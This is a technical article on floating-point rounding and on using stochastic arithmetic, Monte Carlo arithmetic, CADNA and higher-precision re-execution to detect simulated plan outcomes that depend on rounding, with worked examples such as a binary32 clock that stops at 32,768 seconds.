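# Stochastic arithmetic and higher-precision re-execution as tests for outcomes that depend on rounding

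## How rounding can decide whether a simulated plan succeeds

Engineers often test a plan in simulation before carrying it out. They specify a robot's movements, or train a policy (a rule that picks an action from the current state), then run it in a physics simulator to see whether it reaches its goal. The simulator uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. The rounding almost never makes a noticeable difference, but occasionally it decides the result, and a plan that succeeds in the simulator would have failed if the computer had rounded some intermediate number the other way or kept more digits.

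Two kinds of test check whether an outcome depends on rounding. One repeats the run with the rounding perturbed at random. The other repeats the run with more digits, or tracks a more accurate value alongside each number during the run. Both come from numerical analysis, where people have used them mostly on scientific programs, so many of their implications for plans and policies are inferred.

### Floating-point numbers

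A floating-point number consists of an integer M, the significand, and an exponent e. Its value is M × 2^(e − p + 1), where p is the number of bits available for M. The survey *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) gives p = 24 for binary32 (single precision) and p = 53 for binary64 (double precision), or roughly 7 and 16 decimal digits.

Since M has a fixed number of bits, the numbers lie close together near zero and further apart as they grow. The gap between neighbours is one ulp (unit in the last place). For a number t of ordinary size, it equals 2^(⌊log₂|t|⌋ − p + 1), so it doubles at every power of two. In binary32, the ulp is about 0.00000012 just above 1, about 0.0039 at 32,768, and 2 at 16,777,216 (2^24).

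The exact sum or product of two such numbers usually falls between two representable numbers. IEEE 754, the standard that most processors follow, requires each basic operation to return the exact result after rounding. By default, the operation rounds to the nearest representable number and breaks ties by choosing the one whose significand is even. Unless the result is enormous or very close to zero, a single operation is therefore off by at most half an ulp. The relative error is at most 2^−p, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in binary32 and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in binary64.

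Errors this small can still make a result wrong. In binary32, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the exact sum lies halfway between two neighbouring binary32 numbers and the tie rule rounds it down. This is called absorption, and a running total that absorbs term after term stagnates. Boldo and colleagues give the example of the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit in exact arithmetic, but whose computed total stops changing once the terms become too small to affect it.

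Subtraction can also expose earlier rounding errors. Lafage (2020), in *Revisiting "What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-point Arithmetic"*, illustrates this with three-digit decimal arithmetic. If a = 3.34 and b = 3.33, the computer gets a − b = 0.01 exactly. But a² = 11.1556 rounds to 11.2 and b² = 11.0889 rounds to 11.1, so a² − b² comes out as 0.1 when the true value is 0.0667. The final subtraction is exact, but it cancels the leading digits that the two squares share and leaves an error from the earlier rounding that is half the size of the true answer. Numerical analysts call this catastrophic cancellation.

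The order of additions matters too. In binary32, (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 gives 16,777,216, while 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) gives 16,777,218. Programmers do not always control which result they get. The Fortran standard lets a compiler evaluate any mathematically equivalent expression that respects the parentheses. C is stricter, but a C compiler may hold intermediate results at a higher precision than the program specifies, or fuse a multiplication and an addition into one operation with one rounding. Parallel programs split long sums into blocks, and the total depends on how the sum is split. David Monniaux's *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* (2008) describes platforms on which the same expression, with the same values and the same compiler, gives different results depending on whether a print statement is nearby.

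### From a small error to a different outcome

A rollout is one simulated execution of a plan or policy from a given starting state. The simulator advances the state in short time steps, each starting from the rounded results of the one before. A success test then turns these numbers into a yes or a no, called the outcome. The nominal run is the original rollout, run in the simulator's ordinary arithmetic, whose success is in question. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that simulators on graphics processors (GPUs) commonly use binary32, a 32-bit format. *Kamino* (2026) introduces a GPU solver for robots and other jointed mechanisms, and compares it with other solvers that offered only 32-bit arithmetic and with the CPU version of the simulator MuJoCo, which uses 64-bit by default.

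Rounding errors in positions and velocities are usually far too small to matter, but they can change the outcome when it depends on a comparison. Bao and Zhang (2013), in *On-the-fly Detection of Instability Problems in Floating-Point Program Execution*, describe a small program that computes z = (x − 1)⁴ in expanded form and prints "hit" or "miss" according to which side of 0.5 the result falls. For x = 1.84089642, the exact value of z is about 0.50000001, so the program should print "hit". The formula is correct, but in single precision the program prints "miss" because the rounding error in z, though small, is larger than the margin between the exact value and 0.5.

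Double precision gives the right answer for that input but still fails on others. Bao and Zhang tested 100,000 billion evenly spaced inputs between 1.84 and 1.85, a range that contains the crossing point. About 3 billion of them gave the wrong answer in single precision, and 8 did in double precision. A better-behaved version of the formula, also in double precision, still gave 2 wrong answers. Extra digits therefore greatly shrink the range of inputs around a threshold that give wrong answers, but do not eliminate it. Even in single precision, only 0.003 per cent of the inputs tested failed, which helps to explain why programs with this weakness can run for years without anyone noticing.

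An unstable branch is a comparison whose result rounding error could reverse. Simulators contain many comparisons that could be unstable, many of them deep inside the physics, well before the success test. Contact is the obvious example, because two bodies either touch at a given step or they do not. *PhysLDM* (2026), a paper on learned simulation of soft objects, includes an experiment in which a conventional GPU simulator dropped a soft tennis racket onto the ground five times, on the same GPU and from byte-identical inputs. The runs differed only because the parallel hardware added numbers in a different order each time. They were at most 0.02 mm apart after one step and practically the same up to the moment of impact. Then the solver had to pick which edge or corner touched first, and a microscopic difference was enough to change the pick. The rackets bounced differently and came to rest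 in visibly different poses, with the same point on the racket up to 442 mm apart between two runs.

The racket is an extreme case. When the same researchers ran 300 scenes twice each, the median difference at the last frame was 1 mm. But in 71 scenes, nearly a quarter, the two runs ended more than 1 per cent of the object's size apart, and all of these pairs had agreed to within a millimetre until the object met the ground. The experiment involved no plans or success test, but its results suggest that a plan's outcome is fairly safe from rounding if measured before any contact and may not be if measured after a collision.

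Robot simulators behave in a similar way. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) simulated a steel ball rolling down a slope into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 cm wide. They ran sixteen copies of the scene side by side with all deliberate randomness switched off. In two of the seven simulators, Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, the cubes in one copy ended on average more than 4 cm from the matching cubes in another, though repeating the whole batch reproduced the same spread. Genesis and MJX showed no variation between copies or between repeats. The researchers attribute the differences to round-off, which they say alters the order in which the solver handles contacts, which constraints it activates and when its iterations stop early, but they did not isolate this cause by experiment. With differences of 4 cm, a test of whether a cube is within 2 cm of its target could easily pass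 in one copy and fail in another.

The perfect repeatability of Genesis and MJX can be misleading, because a deterministic simulator rounds the same way every time. If rounding happens to make a plan succeed, the plan will succeed on every repeat.

### Two meanings of "rounding-dependent"

A rounding is admissible if it returns one of the two floating-point neighbours of the exact result, or if it arises from an order of evaluation that the language and hardware permit. If a plan succeeds under some admissible roundings and fails under others, neither outcome can count as the simulator's answer, because another compiler or processor could correctly have produced the opposite one.

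A program's outcome may also differ from what it would be in exact arithmetic, with the same equations, time step, constants and thresholds but no rounding. Bao and Zhang call an execution unstable if some discrete result, such as the branch the program takes or the array entry it looks up, differs from what infinite precision would give.

*BMOA* (Jiang, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), a method for diagnosing the numerical differences that compilers introduce, keeps these comparisons separate because the result of one does not imply the result of the other. In its running example, a program adds binary32 numbers of very different sizes. The program returns 61 when compiled strictly and 992 when the compiler may regroup the additions, while a reference calculation with 90 decimal digits gives 1,952. Regrouping therefore roughly halved the error, though someone who saw only the first two results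 might think it had made the sum less accurate.

The example has no success test, but adding one shows how the two meanings differ. Suppose a plan succeeds if the total exceeds a threshold.

| Threshold | Strict order (61) | Regrouped (992) | Reference (1,952) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | success | success | success |
| 500 | failure | success | success |
| 1,500 | failure | failure | success |

With the threshold at 50, a total that is wrong by a factor of thirty still gives the correct outcome. At 500, the outcome depends on the order of addition, but a nominal run that happened to use the regrouped order would give the same outcome as exact arithmetic. At 1,500, both binary32 runs give the same wrong outcome.

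Randomised runs test for variation among admissible roundings. They sample many more roundings than the two in the table, so they might well expose the failure at 1,500, but they aren't guaranteed to. Running again at higher precision only approximates a comparison with exact arithmetic, as Bao and Zhang's eight difficult inputs show. The approximation is often good. In all 162 controlled cases that Jiang and colleagues examined, binary64 and the 90-digit reference agreed on whether a compiler setting had made the binary32 result better, worse or no different. Those calculations were small, though, and binary64 can drift much further from the exact result over a rollout of a million steps.

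A higher-precision re-run isolates the effect of rounding only if it uses the same program. Jiang and colleagues also tried a reference that stayed in binary32 but used a more stable algorithm, and it reversed the verdict in 20 of the 162 cases.

### Time-step error and wrong physics

Even with exact arithmetic, a simulator would have errors, because it replaces continuous motion with discrete steps. The simplest scheme, Euler's method, moves an object at each step by its current velocity times the step length h. For a stone falling from rest for a time T, the true distance is gT²/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, while Euler's method gives gT(T − h)/2. Over one second with h = 0.01 s, the simulated stone falls 4.9 cm short. Rounding in binary32 adds less than a tenth of a millimetre to that error. Neither different rounding nor more digits would recover the missing 4.9 cm. A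 shorter step would reduce the error, but only up to a point, because it also requires more rounded operations and makes the increments so small that they may start to be lost when added to the running totals.

Search algorithms have often exploited a simulator's time step. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated animals, describes several cases. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, and he first used Euler's method to simulate swimming. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts so fast that integration errors accumulated and propelled them through the water at impossible speeds. In a later project by Cheney and colleagues, the simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Bodies evolved to have so few cells that their lowest cells could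 sink into the ground between steps, and the corrective force that pushed those cells back out sent the bodies skimming across the floor.

Other exploits in the collection come from faults in the model or its code. Sims's jumping creatures evolved to knock two of their own corners together, which triggered an error in the collision routine that threw them into the air. In a simulation of aircraft landing on a carrier, evolved controllers applied forces so great that the stored number overflowed to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing. Overflow is an arithmetic error, but it comes from the limited range of stored numbers, not their limited precision. Most exploits of these kinds would still work in every re-run with different rounding.

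Sims warned in his 1994 account of the creatures that a simulator used for optimisation has to be reasonably accurate, because evolving creatures will inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaks energy, and even round-off errors. The exploits that *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* records from his work came from integration and collision handling, so his remark about round-off is better read as a prediction about search than as a report of an actual case.

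A search for successful plans can reasonably be expected to find some that pass only because of rounding. Suppose (the figures are invented) that three candidate plans in 100,000 pass a test only because of rounding, and that one in a million passes on its merits. Someone who checks a single arbitrary plan will almost never see a spurious pass, but a search through a million candidates will return about thirty of them as successes, along with one sound plan. Evolutionary and similar methods increase the problem because they generate new candidates from those that scored well, which concentrates later candidates around the error. An optimised plan therefore needs a rounding test much more than an arbitrary one does, even in a simulator whose rounding errors are harmless in ordinary use.

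### A clock that stops

A simulator might keep the time of an episode in binary32 and add 0.001 s at every step. The task has a deadline at 32,850 s, and the success test fails any plan that is unfinished when the clock reaches that time. The clock now reads 32,768 s, a little over nine hours.

At 32,768 s the ulp is 2⁻⁸ s, or about 0.0039 s. The exact sum, 32,768.001, lies between 32,768 and 32,768.0039 and is much nearer to the lower number, so rounding to nearest returns 32,768. Every later step gives the same result, so the simulated time never reaches the deadline and the plan is never counted as late, however long it takes.

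Between 16,384 s and 32,768 s, the clock runs at almost double speed. The ulp in this range is about 0.00195 s, and a step of 0.001 s is slightly more than half of that, so every addition rounds up to a whole ulp. The clock stops when it reaches exactly 32,768 s.

Few episodes last nine hours, but a clock that keeps running across episodes can reach that value, and clocks have also caused problems outside simulators. Petzold (2010) considered a game program that computes an angle from its running time. After a full day, a single-precision clock has to hold 86,400 s, where the ulp is twice as large again. Bao and Zhang describe a Patriot missile battery that failed to intercept an incoming missile in 1991, and 28 people died. The system converted clock time to a real number with at most 24 bits of precision, and its prediction of where the missile would appear had drifted away from the target.

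In binary64 the ulp at 32,768 is 2⁻³⁷ s, about 7 × 10⁻¹² s, which is small enough for the clock to advance, so the deadline arrives and the dawdling plan fails. The plan's success in binary32 therefore depended on rounding in the sense that it differed from the result in exact arithmetic. It also depended on rounding in the other sense, because rounding up would have advanced the clock at every step and random rounding would have advanced it at some steps.

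Even the binary64 clock is slightly inexact. Each addition loses a little under half an ulp, and over the 82,000 steps to the deadline the losses add up to about 0.3 microseconds. The clock would reach 32,850 s on step 82,000 in exact arithmetic, but in binary64 it is still slightly short and crosses on step 82,001. The deadline still arrives, but a plan that finishes on step 82,001 could succeed because of rounding if the simulator checks for completion before it checks the clock.

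## Random rounding and Monte Carlo arithmetic

The binary32 clock stops at 32,768 s in every repeat of the nominal run. Random rounding replaces rounding to nearest with a random draw. The program and its inputs stay the same, but each run rounds differently, and the scatter of the results indicates how much the rounding matters. There are several ways to make the draw, and the clock's speed depends on which one is used.

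### Up or down at random

*Verificarlo, Verrou, Interflop* (Petit, Oliveira and colleagues, 2019), a set of slides about two tools for random rounding, uses the binary32 sum 13,631,488 + 10.4 as an example. The exact result is 13,631,498.4. Consecutive binary32 numbers of this size differ by 1, so the computer must return either 13,631,498 or 13,631,499. Rounding to nearest always returns the first.

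The CESTAC method, which Vignes developed in 1974, keeps the exact result of an operation if it is a floating-point number. Otherwise, it returns the floating-point neighbour below or above, each with probability 1/2 (Sohier, de Oliveira Castro and colleagues, 2018, *Confidence Intervals for Stochastic Arithmetic*). The CADNA library uses this rule.

Under stochastic rounding, if the exact result lies a fraction q of the way from the lower neighbour to the upper one, the computer rounds up with probability q and down with probability 1 − q. In the example, q is 0.4, so the sum comes out as 13,631,499 in 40 per cent of runs, and the average over many runs is the exact result. Under the CESTAC rule, the average is 13,631,498.5, which is a tenth of an ulp too high.

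In *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis*, Connolly, Higham and Mary define both rules and prove that only the weighted one has an expected error of zero. The CESTAC rule is off by (1/2 − q) ulp on average. These errors tend to cancel if q varies between operations, but they add up when a program repeats the same addition, because q is then the same each time.

### Parker's noise formula

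In 1997 Stott Parker proposed a more general scheme in the report *Monte Carlo arithmetic*. It adds noise to a number x:

inexact(x) = x + 2^(e_x − t) · ξ

Here e_x = ⌊log₂|x|⌋ + 1 gives the size of x, ξ is a uniform random number between −1/2 and 1/2, and t is the virtual precision, the number of significant bits above the noise. For 13,631,498.4, e_x is 24. With t = 24, the noise lies between −0.5 and 0.5, a range one binary32 ulp wide. With t = 20, it lies between −8 and 8, roughly as if the machine kept only 20 significant bits.

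A program can apply the formula to an operation's inputs, its result, or both. Parker called noise on the inputs "precision bounding" and noise on the result "random rounding", but "random rounding" now also covers the coin-tossing rules, so "input noise" and "result noise" are clearer.

| Variant | What replaces x ∘ y | What it mainly exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Result noise | round(inexact(x ∘ y)) | rounding and absorption during the run |
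| Input noise | round(inexact(x) ∘ inexact(y)) | cancellation of digits that were already uncertain |
| Full Monte Carlo arithmetic | round(inexact(inexact(x) ∘ inexact(y))) | both |

*MCALIB* (Frechtling and Leong, 2013) describes a C library that implements the full version of Monte Carlo arithmetic. For each operation, the library copies the two operands into a wider format, adds noise to each, computes the result, adds noise to that, and rounds to the original format. Without the wider format, noise smaller than an ulp would be lost before it could affect the rounding. The library adds no noise to zeros. It also adds none to comparisons, so a success test still compares its numbers exactly, and its outcome can change only if those numbers have changed.

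Input noise and result noise can give different answers to the same subtraction. Petit and colleagues compute 9,633,812 − 9,633,792 in binary32. The exact answer, 20, is representable, and every run with result noise returns it. With input noise at t = 24, three runs gave 19.98, 20.06 and 19.88. After the cancellation, uncertainty in the last digit of an input becomes several per cent of the answer.

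That scatter is a real warning if the inputs are measured distances, accurate to about half a unit, because the answer is then doubtful. If they are counts of simulation steps, the answer is exactly 20 and the scatter is a false alarm. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so Frechtling and Leong let the developer decide which values are exact and switch the noise on or off accordingly.

Result noise can still reveal a cancellation if the earlier errors arose during the same run. In Lafage's three-digit calculation of a² − b², stochastic rounding would turn the first square, 11.1556, into 11.1 or 11.2 and the second, 11.0889, into 11.0 or 11.1. The difference would then be 0 in 39 per cent of runs, 0.1 in 54 per cent and 0.2 in 6 per cent. The final subtraction adds no noise, but the scatter from the squares is as large as the answer. Result noise does not capture uncertainty that was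 present before the run began, in measured data or in constants such as 0.1 that binary cannot store exactly.

### When result noise becomes stochastic rounding

Setting t equal to the precision of the format (24 for binary32, 53 for binary64) makes result noise equivalent to stochastic rounding. Let the exact result be a + q·u, where a is the floating-point number below it and u is the ulp. At this setting the noise is u·ξ. Rounding to nearest then goes up to a + u if the noisy value lies above the midpoint:

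a + q·u + u·ξ > a + u/2, or ξ > 1/2 − q.

Since ξ is uniform on (−1/2, 1/2), this happens with probability q, which is the rule for stochastic rounding.

If the operation is exact, q is zero, and the result would change only if ξ exceeded 1/2, which it never does. Petit and colleagues illustrate this by adding 0.25 to a binary64 total 10,000 times, which gives 2,500 in every run. When they add 0.1 instead, each run gives a slightly different total.

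The formula has an exception at powers of two, where the gap below a number is half the gap above it, so noise just narrow enough for the upper gap is too wide for the lower one. Applying the formula literally in binary32 would turn 0.5 + 0.5 into the number just below 1 in a quarter of runs. An implementation can avoid this by checking whether a result is exact before adding noise.

Random rounding leaves exact operations unchanged, but it can break identities that hold under rounding to nearest. Connolly and colleagues list several that fail under both the weighted rule and the CESTAC rule. If a program divides an interval of length 1 into ten steps of length h, rounding to nearest guarantees that 10 × h is exactly 1, but random rounding may give a neighbour of 1. The ratio x/√(x² + y²), which is the cosine of an angle in a right-angled triangle, can exceed 1 under random rounding, and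 its arccosine is then undefined. Connolly and colleagues therefore warn against simply replacing rounding to nearest with random rounding. When a plan is tested this way, a random run may fail because the simulator's code relies on rounding to nearest, even though the nominal run was sound.

### Counting the digits that agree

Repeated runs give a set of values for each number of interest, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Parker's estimate of the number of significant decimal digits is

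s = −log₁₀(σ/|μ|).

The quantity s is roughly the number of leading digits that the runs share. In the subtraction above, the two noises give σ = 0.41 around a mean of 20, so s is 1.7 digits.

Sohier and colleagues check the estimate on a pair of linear equations that William Kahan devised to be very sensitive to rounding. The exact solution is 2 and −2. Ordinary binary64 arithmetic gets about 8.7 digits of the first value right, and the estimate from 10,000 randomised runs is 8.6. The method needs no prior knowledge of the solution, which makes it useful for simulators, where nobody knows the exact answer.

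Parker's method does not assume normally distributed results, but the usual reading of s as a count of reliable digits does. According to Petit and colleagues, if the results are normal and centred on the reference value, the last bit that the formula counts has a 68 per cent chance of being right. Subtracting 1.37 bits, or 0.4 of a decimal digit, raises this to 99 per cent. The formula is also misleading when the mean is close to zero. For example, the computed velocity of a block at rest might scatter around zero by a harmless 10⁻⁹ m/s, but by the formula none of its digits would be reliable.

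A more serious limitation is that s compares the random runs only with their own mean. Applying it to the exact result assumes that the population is centred there, which was not quite true even for Kahan's equations: with 10,000 runs, Sohier and colleagues found that the mean differed slightly from the true solution. Applying it to the nominal run assumes that the nominal result is a typical member of the same population, which can be badly wrong, as the clock example will show.

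### Varying the virtual precision

Lowering t shows how much precision a computation has to spare. In a well-behaved calculation, each extra bit of t halves the relative scatter σ/|μ|. Frechtling and Leong define the number of bits lost as

K = t − log₂(|μ|/σ).

The program is run 100 times at each precision t to find the range in which K stays constant. The lowest precision in that range is the minimum at which the computation behaves predictably.

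One of Frechtling and Leong's examples is a polynomial of degree 20 that equals exactly 1 at z = 1. Written out in powers of z, it has coefficients of up to about six and a half million, which have to cancel to leave 1. At z = 1, they found a loss of 24 bits and a minimum precision of 19 bits. Since binary32 has only 24 bits, no reliable bits are left, and at t = 24 the scatter was larger than the mean. An answer as accurate as binary32 normally gives requires about 24 + 24 bits, which they round up to 49. At t = 49 the relative scatter fell to 3.4 × 10⁻⁸. At z = 0, where nothing cancels, the same polynomial lost only half a bit.

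The method worked less well on L-BFGS, an optimisation routine that improves a guess step by step until it is good enough. With one version of the routine, the results failed a normality test at 47 of the 53 precisions, and Frechtling and Leong concluded that the digit counts should be rejected. They blame the fact that the routine is iterative. Noise can change the number of iterations, so different runs may in effect perform different calculations. A rollout full of contacts is probably more like L-BFGS than like a polynomial, because a contact solver also iterates until it meets a tolerance.

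One can still lower t and watch a plan's outcome instead of its digits. A plan that succeeds in every run at t = 16 tolerates far larger errors than one that starts to fail at t = 23. But a failure at t = 16 does not show that the binary32 outcome depends on rounding, because noise at that level is much larger than the rounding error of any single binary32 operation. Setting t above the format's own precision makes the noise too small. At t = 26, the noise in a binary32 program cannot push the clock past the midpoint between two adjacent numbers, so the clock stays stopped in every run.

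### The clock over 100,000 steps

At 32,768 s, a step of 0.001 s is 0.256 of an ulp, so q is 0.256. Stochastic rounding leaves the clock unchanged on about three steps in four and advances it by a whole ulp, 0.00390625 s, on the rest. The average advance per step is 0.256 × 0.00390625 s = 0.001 s, which matches the intended step. After 100,000 steps, the clock has advanced by 100 s on average.

In *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding*, El Arar, Fasi and colleagues (2024) derive the variance of a single stochastic rounding as ulp² × q(1 − q). For the clock this is 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ s². Since q stays the same until the ulp next changes, at 65,536 s, the variances of the steps add up to 0.29 s² over 100,000 steps, a standard deviation of 0.54 s.

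The CESTAC rule moves the clock forward on half of the steps, so it advances by 100,000 × 0.00390625/2 = 195.3 s.

| Rounding | Average advance | Standard deviation | Parker's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| To nearest (nominal run) | 0 s | none | – |
| Stochastic | 100.0 s | 0.54 s | 4.8 digits |
| CESTAC rule | 195.3 s | 0.62 s | 4.7 digits |
| Exact arithmetic | 100.0 s | none | – |

The stochastic runs have a mean of 32,868 s, and −log₁₀(0.54/32,868) is 4.8, so their clocks are good to nearly five digits. The nominal clock is 100 s behind, which leaves it about 2.5 correct digits. It lies 185 standard deviations from the mean of the runs that were supposed to represent it. Stochastic rounding would reproduce it only if all 100,000 draws went down, which has a chance of about 1 in 10^12,843. Agreement among the stochastic runs therefore can't show whether the nominal run is accurate unless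 the two are compared.

The CESTAC runs agree among themselves almost as well, on a time that is 95 s too late.

These differences affect whether a plan passes the test. The deadline in the example is 32,850 s, or 82 s after the clock stops. A plan that needs another 100 s succeeds in the nominal run but would fail in exact arithmetic. It also fails in practically every stochastic run, so comparing outcomes exposes the problem. A plan that needs only 60 s is sound, and it succeeds under stochastic rounding. Under the CESTAC rule, however, the clock advances by about 117 s during this plan, so the plan fails and the test raises a false alarm.

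Stochastic rounding can also cause false alarms, but only close to the deadline. A plan that finishes 0.3 s early would appear late in about 27 per cent of stochastic runs, because the rounding noise accumulates over 81,700 steps.

### Why the errors grow more slowly

After n steps the nominal clock is 0.001·n seconds behind, while the stochastic clock is typically off by about 0.0017·√n seconds. At 100 steps these errors are 0.1 s and 0.017 s, and at a million steps they are 1,000 s and 1.7 s. Theoretical error bounds differ in the same way. *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys stochastic rounding bounds for many algorithms that hold with high probability and grow like √n·u, where u is the relative error of one rounding. The worst-case bounds for rounding to nearest grow like n·u.

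Connolly and colleagues proved that the slower growth needs no further assumptions about the rounding errors. Each error depends on numbers that earlier errors have altered, so the errors are not independent. But the next error averages zero whatever the earlier ones were, which is enough to apply a standard inequality from probability theory. If each of n errors is at most u in size, the chance that their sum exceeds λ√n·u is at most 2·exp(−λ²/2), which for λ = 4 is less than one in a thousand. A single stochastic rounding can be off by almost a whole ulp, so u is twice as large as for rounding to nearest, but over many steps this matters much less than the change from n to √n.

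In *Verificarlo*, Denis, de Oliveira Castro and Petit (2015) tested a summation routine that an optimising compiler had reduced to a plain running total by removing its error correction. They ran it 1,000 times at each length n, and the relative scatter of the results grew in line with √n.

Rounding to nearest usually does better than its worst case. When Connolly and colleagues multiplied and summed random numbers of both signs, errors did not grow with n under either rounding to nearest or stochastic rounding, and rounding to nearest was slightly more accurate. It does badly on long sums of terms with the same sign, and simulators contain many of these, including clocks, distances travelled and fuel used. The survey by El Arar and colleagues also reports that in a 100-year climate simulation in 16-bit arithmetic, rounding to nearest introduced systematic errors, whereas stochastic rounding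 gave results close to those of binary32 and binary64.

However, the average of many stochastic runs is not always the exact answer. Connolly and colleagues prove that it is for sums, matrix products and certain simple systems of equations. The proof fails once a program divides by a number it has computed, because the average of 1/X is not 1 divided by the average of X. General methods for solving linear equations constantly perform such divisions. El Arar, Fasi and colleagues (2026) report in *Probabilistic Error Analysis of Limited-Precision Stochastic Rounding* that the usual ways of computing a statistical variance are also biased under stochastic rounding, even though each rounding is unbiased. A physics engine both solves equations and branches on the results, so the mean of its random runs is at best an approximation to exact arithmetic.

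### Too few random bits

All of these results assume that the computer rounds up with probability exactly q. In practice it has only r random bits, so it truncates the exact result r bits past the end of the format and uses those extra bits to set the probability. This makes q a multiple of 2^−r.

| Random bits | Probability of rounding up | Average advance in 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 s |
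| 2 to 7 | 0.25 | 97.7 s |
| 8 | 0.2539 | 99.2 s |
| 9 | 0.2559 | 99.9 s |
| unlimited | 0.256 | 100.0 s |

The clock stops again with a single random bit. It loses 2.3 s with two to seven random bits, which is more than four times the standard deviation.

The 2024 analysis by El Arar and colleagues bounds the error in such cases by the sum of a random part, which grows like √n·u, and a bias, which grows like n·u·2^−r. The two are equal when 2^r = √n, which leads to their rule of thumb that r should be about half of log₂ n, rounded up. For 100,000 steps the rule gives 9 bits, which is also where the bias in the table, 0.05 s, drops well below the random scatter. Their 2026 paper suggests applying the rule to the longest chain of operations through which an error can pass. On that basis, a rollout of a million steps would need about 10 bits, although nobody has tested the rule on a physics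 simulator.

Fitzgibbon and Felix (2025), in *On Stochastic Rounding with Few Random Bits*, calculate that the simplest implementation with r random bits rounds low by an average of 2^−(r+1) of the gap between neighbouring numbers. When they trained a small language model with 8-bit weights and three random bits, training soon diverged with this implementation but converged with two versions that corrected the bias. With ordinary rounding to nearest, training stagnated, as the nominal clock did.

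Their corrections remove the bias only on average over all the values that might need rounding, not for each particular value. The clock rounds the same fraction at every step, so with three random bits, both corrected versions would still round up with probability 0.25, and the clock would still lose 2.3 s.

Current chips mostly offer stochastic rounding for results in formats of 16 bits or fewer, with between 7 and 24 random bits according to the survey. The survey lists stochastic rounding in ordinary 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic units as a subject for future study. Testing a binary32 simulator this way therefore requires emulating the rounding in software, where using more random bits only increases the running time.

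## CADNA and discrete stochastic arithmetic

The experiments described so far run a program many times with random rounding and compare the results afterwards. CADNA, a library for Fortran, C and C++ programs, instead compares results during a single run. It carries three randomly rounded copies of every number through the program in lockstep, so it can estimate the accuracy of any number at any line and log a warning when a comparison in the program depends on rounding. This works well for finding the places where rounding could change a plan's outcome, but poorly for finding out whether the outcome would change, because all three copies have to follow the same path through the program.

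### Three copies of every number

To use CADNA, a programmer declares variables with the library's own types. Each variable then holds three floating-point values, and the library redefines arithmetic to act on all of them. To add two numbers, it adds their first copies, their second copies and their third copies separately. It rounds each sum up or down with equal probability, following the CESTAC rule. The three rounding choices are not all independent, because the third copy always rounds the opposite way to the second (Chotin and Mehrez, 2002, *A Floating-Point Unit Using Stochastic Arithmetic Compliant With The IEEE-754 Standard*).

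The spread of the copies gives an estimate of the number of correct decimal digits:

C = log₁₀(√N · |mean| / (τ · σ))

Here N is the number of copies, σ is their standard deviation (with N − 1 in the denominator), and τ comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the error in estimating the true spread from only a few samples. For N = 3 and 95 per cent confidence, τ is 4.303. Some papers on CADNA print 4.43 or 4.4303, apparently by mistake, but this changes C by only about a hundredth of a digit. With N = 3 and τ = 4.303, C is Parker's estimate minus 0.4 of a digit.

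Suppose a simulator computes the distance between the centres of two balls in binary32, and the three copies are 0.5000002, 0.4999999 and 0.5000001 m. Their standard deviation is 0.00000015 m, so C is 6.1 and CADNA prints about six digits of the mean. In *CADNA*, Jézéquel and Chesneaux (2008) give a case where the exact answer is known. Ordinary binary64 arithmetic gave the determinant of an ill-conditioned matrix as 3.0286 × 10⁻⁶⁵, but the true value is 3.0191 × 10⁻⁶⁵. CADNA printed only the correct digits, 3.0 × 10⁻⁶⁵.

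Using more than three copies adds little precision, because N enters the formula only through its square root and through τ. Leaving τ aside, one more digit would require a hundred times as many copies. In *Principles of Discrete Stochastic Arithmetic (DSA)* (2019), Jézéquel calculates that with three copies, C is too high by a digit or more in 0.054 per cent of cases and too low by a digit or more in 29 per cent. The estimate is therefore cautious, provided that the rounding errors behave as the theory assumes.

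CADNA does not sample every rounding error in C++ programs. Lamotte, Chesneaux and Jézéquel (2010) report in *CADNA C* that on 64-bit processors, the GNU compiler's mathematical functions can give wrong results or fail badly when the rounding direction changes. On those systems, CADNA therefore computes sines, cosines and similar functions with ordinary rounding to nearest. Scatter in an angle still carries through to its sine, but the copies do not sample the rounding error of the sine function itself. A robot simulator calls these functions constantly to compute limb positions.

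### Comparisons inside the noise

If C is zero or negative, rounding has left no reliable digits. CADNA calls such a number a computational zero and prints it as @.0. A number whose three copies are all exactly 0 is also a computational zero. A computational zero can have a very large computed value. In one of Jézéquel and Chesneaux's tests, ordinary binary64 arithmetic gave about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ for a formula whose true value is −0.827, and CADNA printed @.0.

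CADNA uses this idea to redefine comparisons:

- X equals Y if X − Y is a computational zero.
- X is greater than Y if its mean is greater and X − Y is not a computational zero.
- X is greater than or equal to Y if its mean is at least as great, or if X − Y is a computational zero.

Suppose the radii of the two balls add up to exactly 0.5 m, and the simulator registers a contact if the distance between their centres is less than that. Subtracting 0.5 from the three copies of the distance gives 0.0000002, −0.0000001 and 0.0000001. The mean is 0.00000007 and the standard deviation is more than twice as large, so C is −0.8 and the difference has no good digits, although the distance had six.

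CADNA therefore treats the distance and the radii as equal. The "less than" test is false, so all three copies take the no-contact branch, including the second, whose own distance is below 0.5. CADNA adds one to its count of unstable branchings and continues. If the programmer had written "less than or equal to", all three copies would have entered the contact routine, although two of them had distances above 0.5. With CADNA, the choice of operator decides every comparison that falls within the rounding noise, whereas in ordinary arithmetic it matters only when two numbers are identical.

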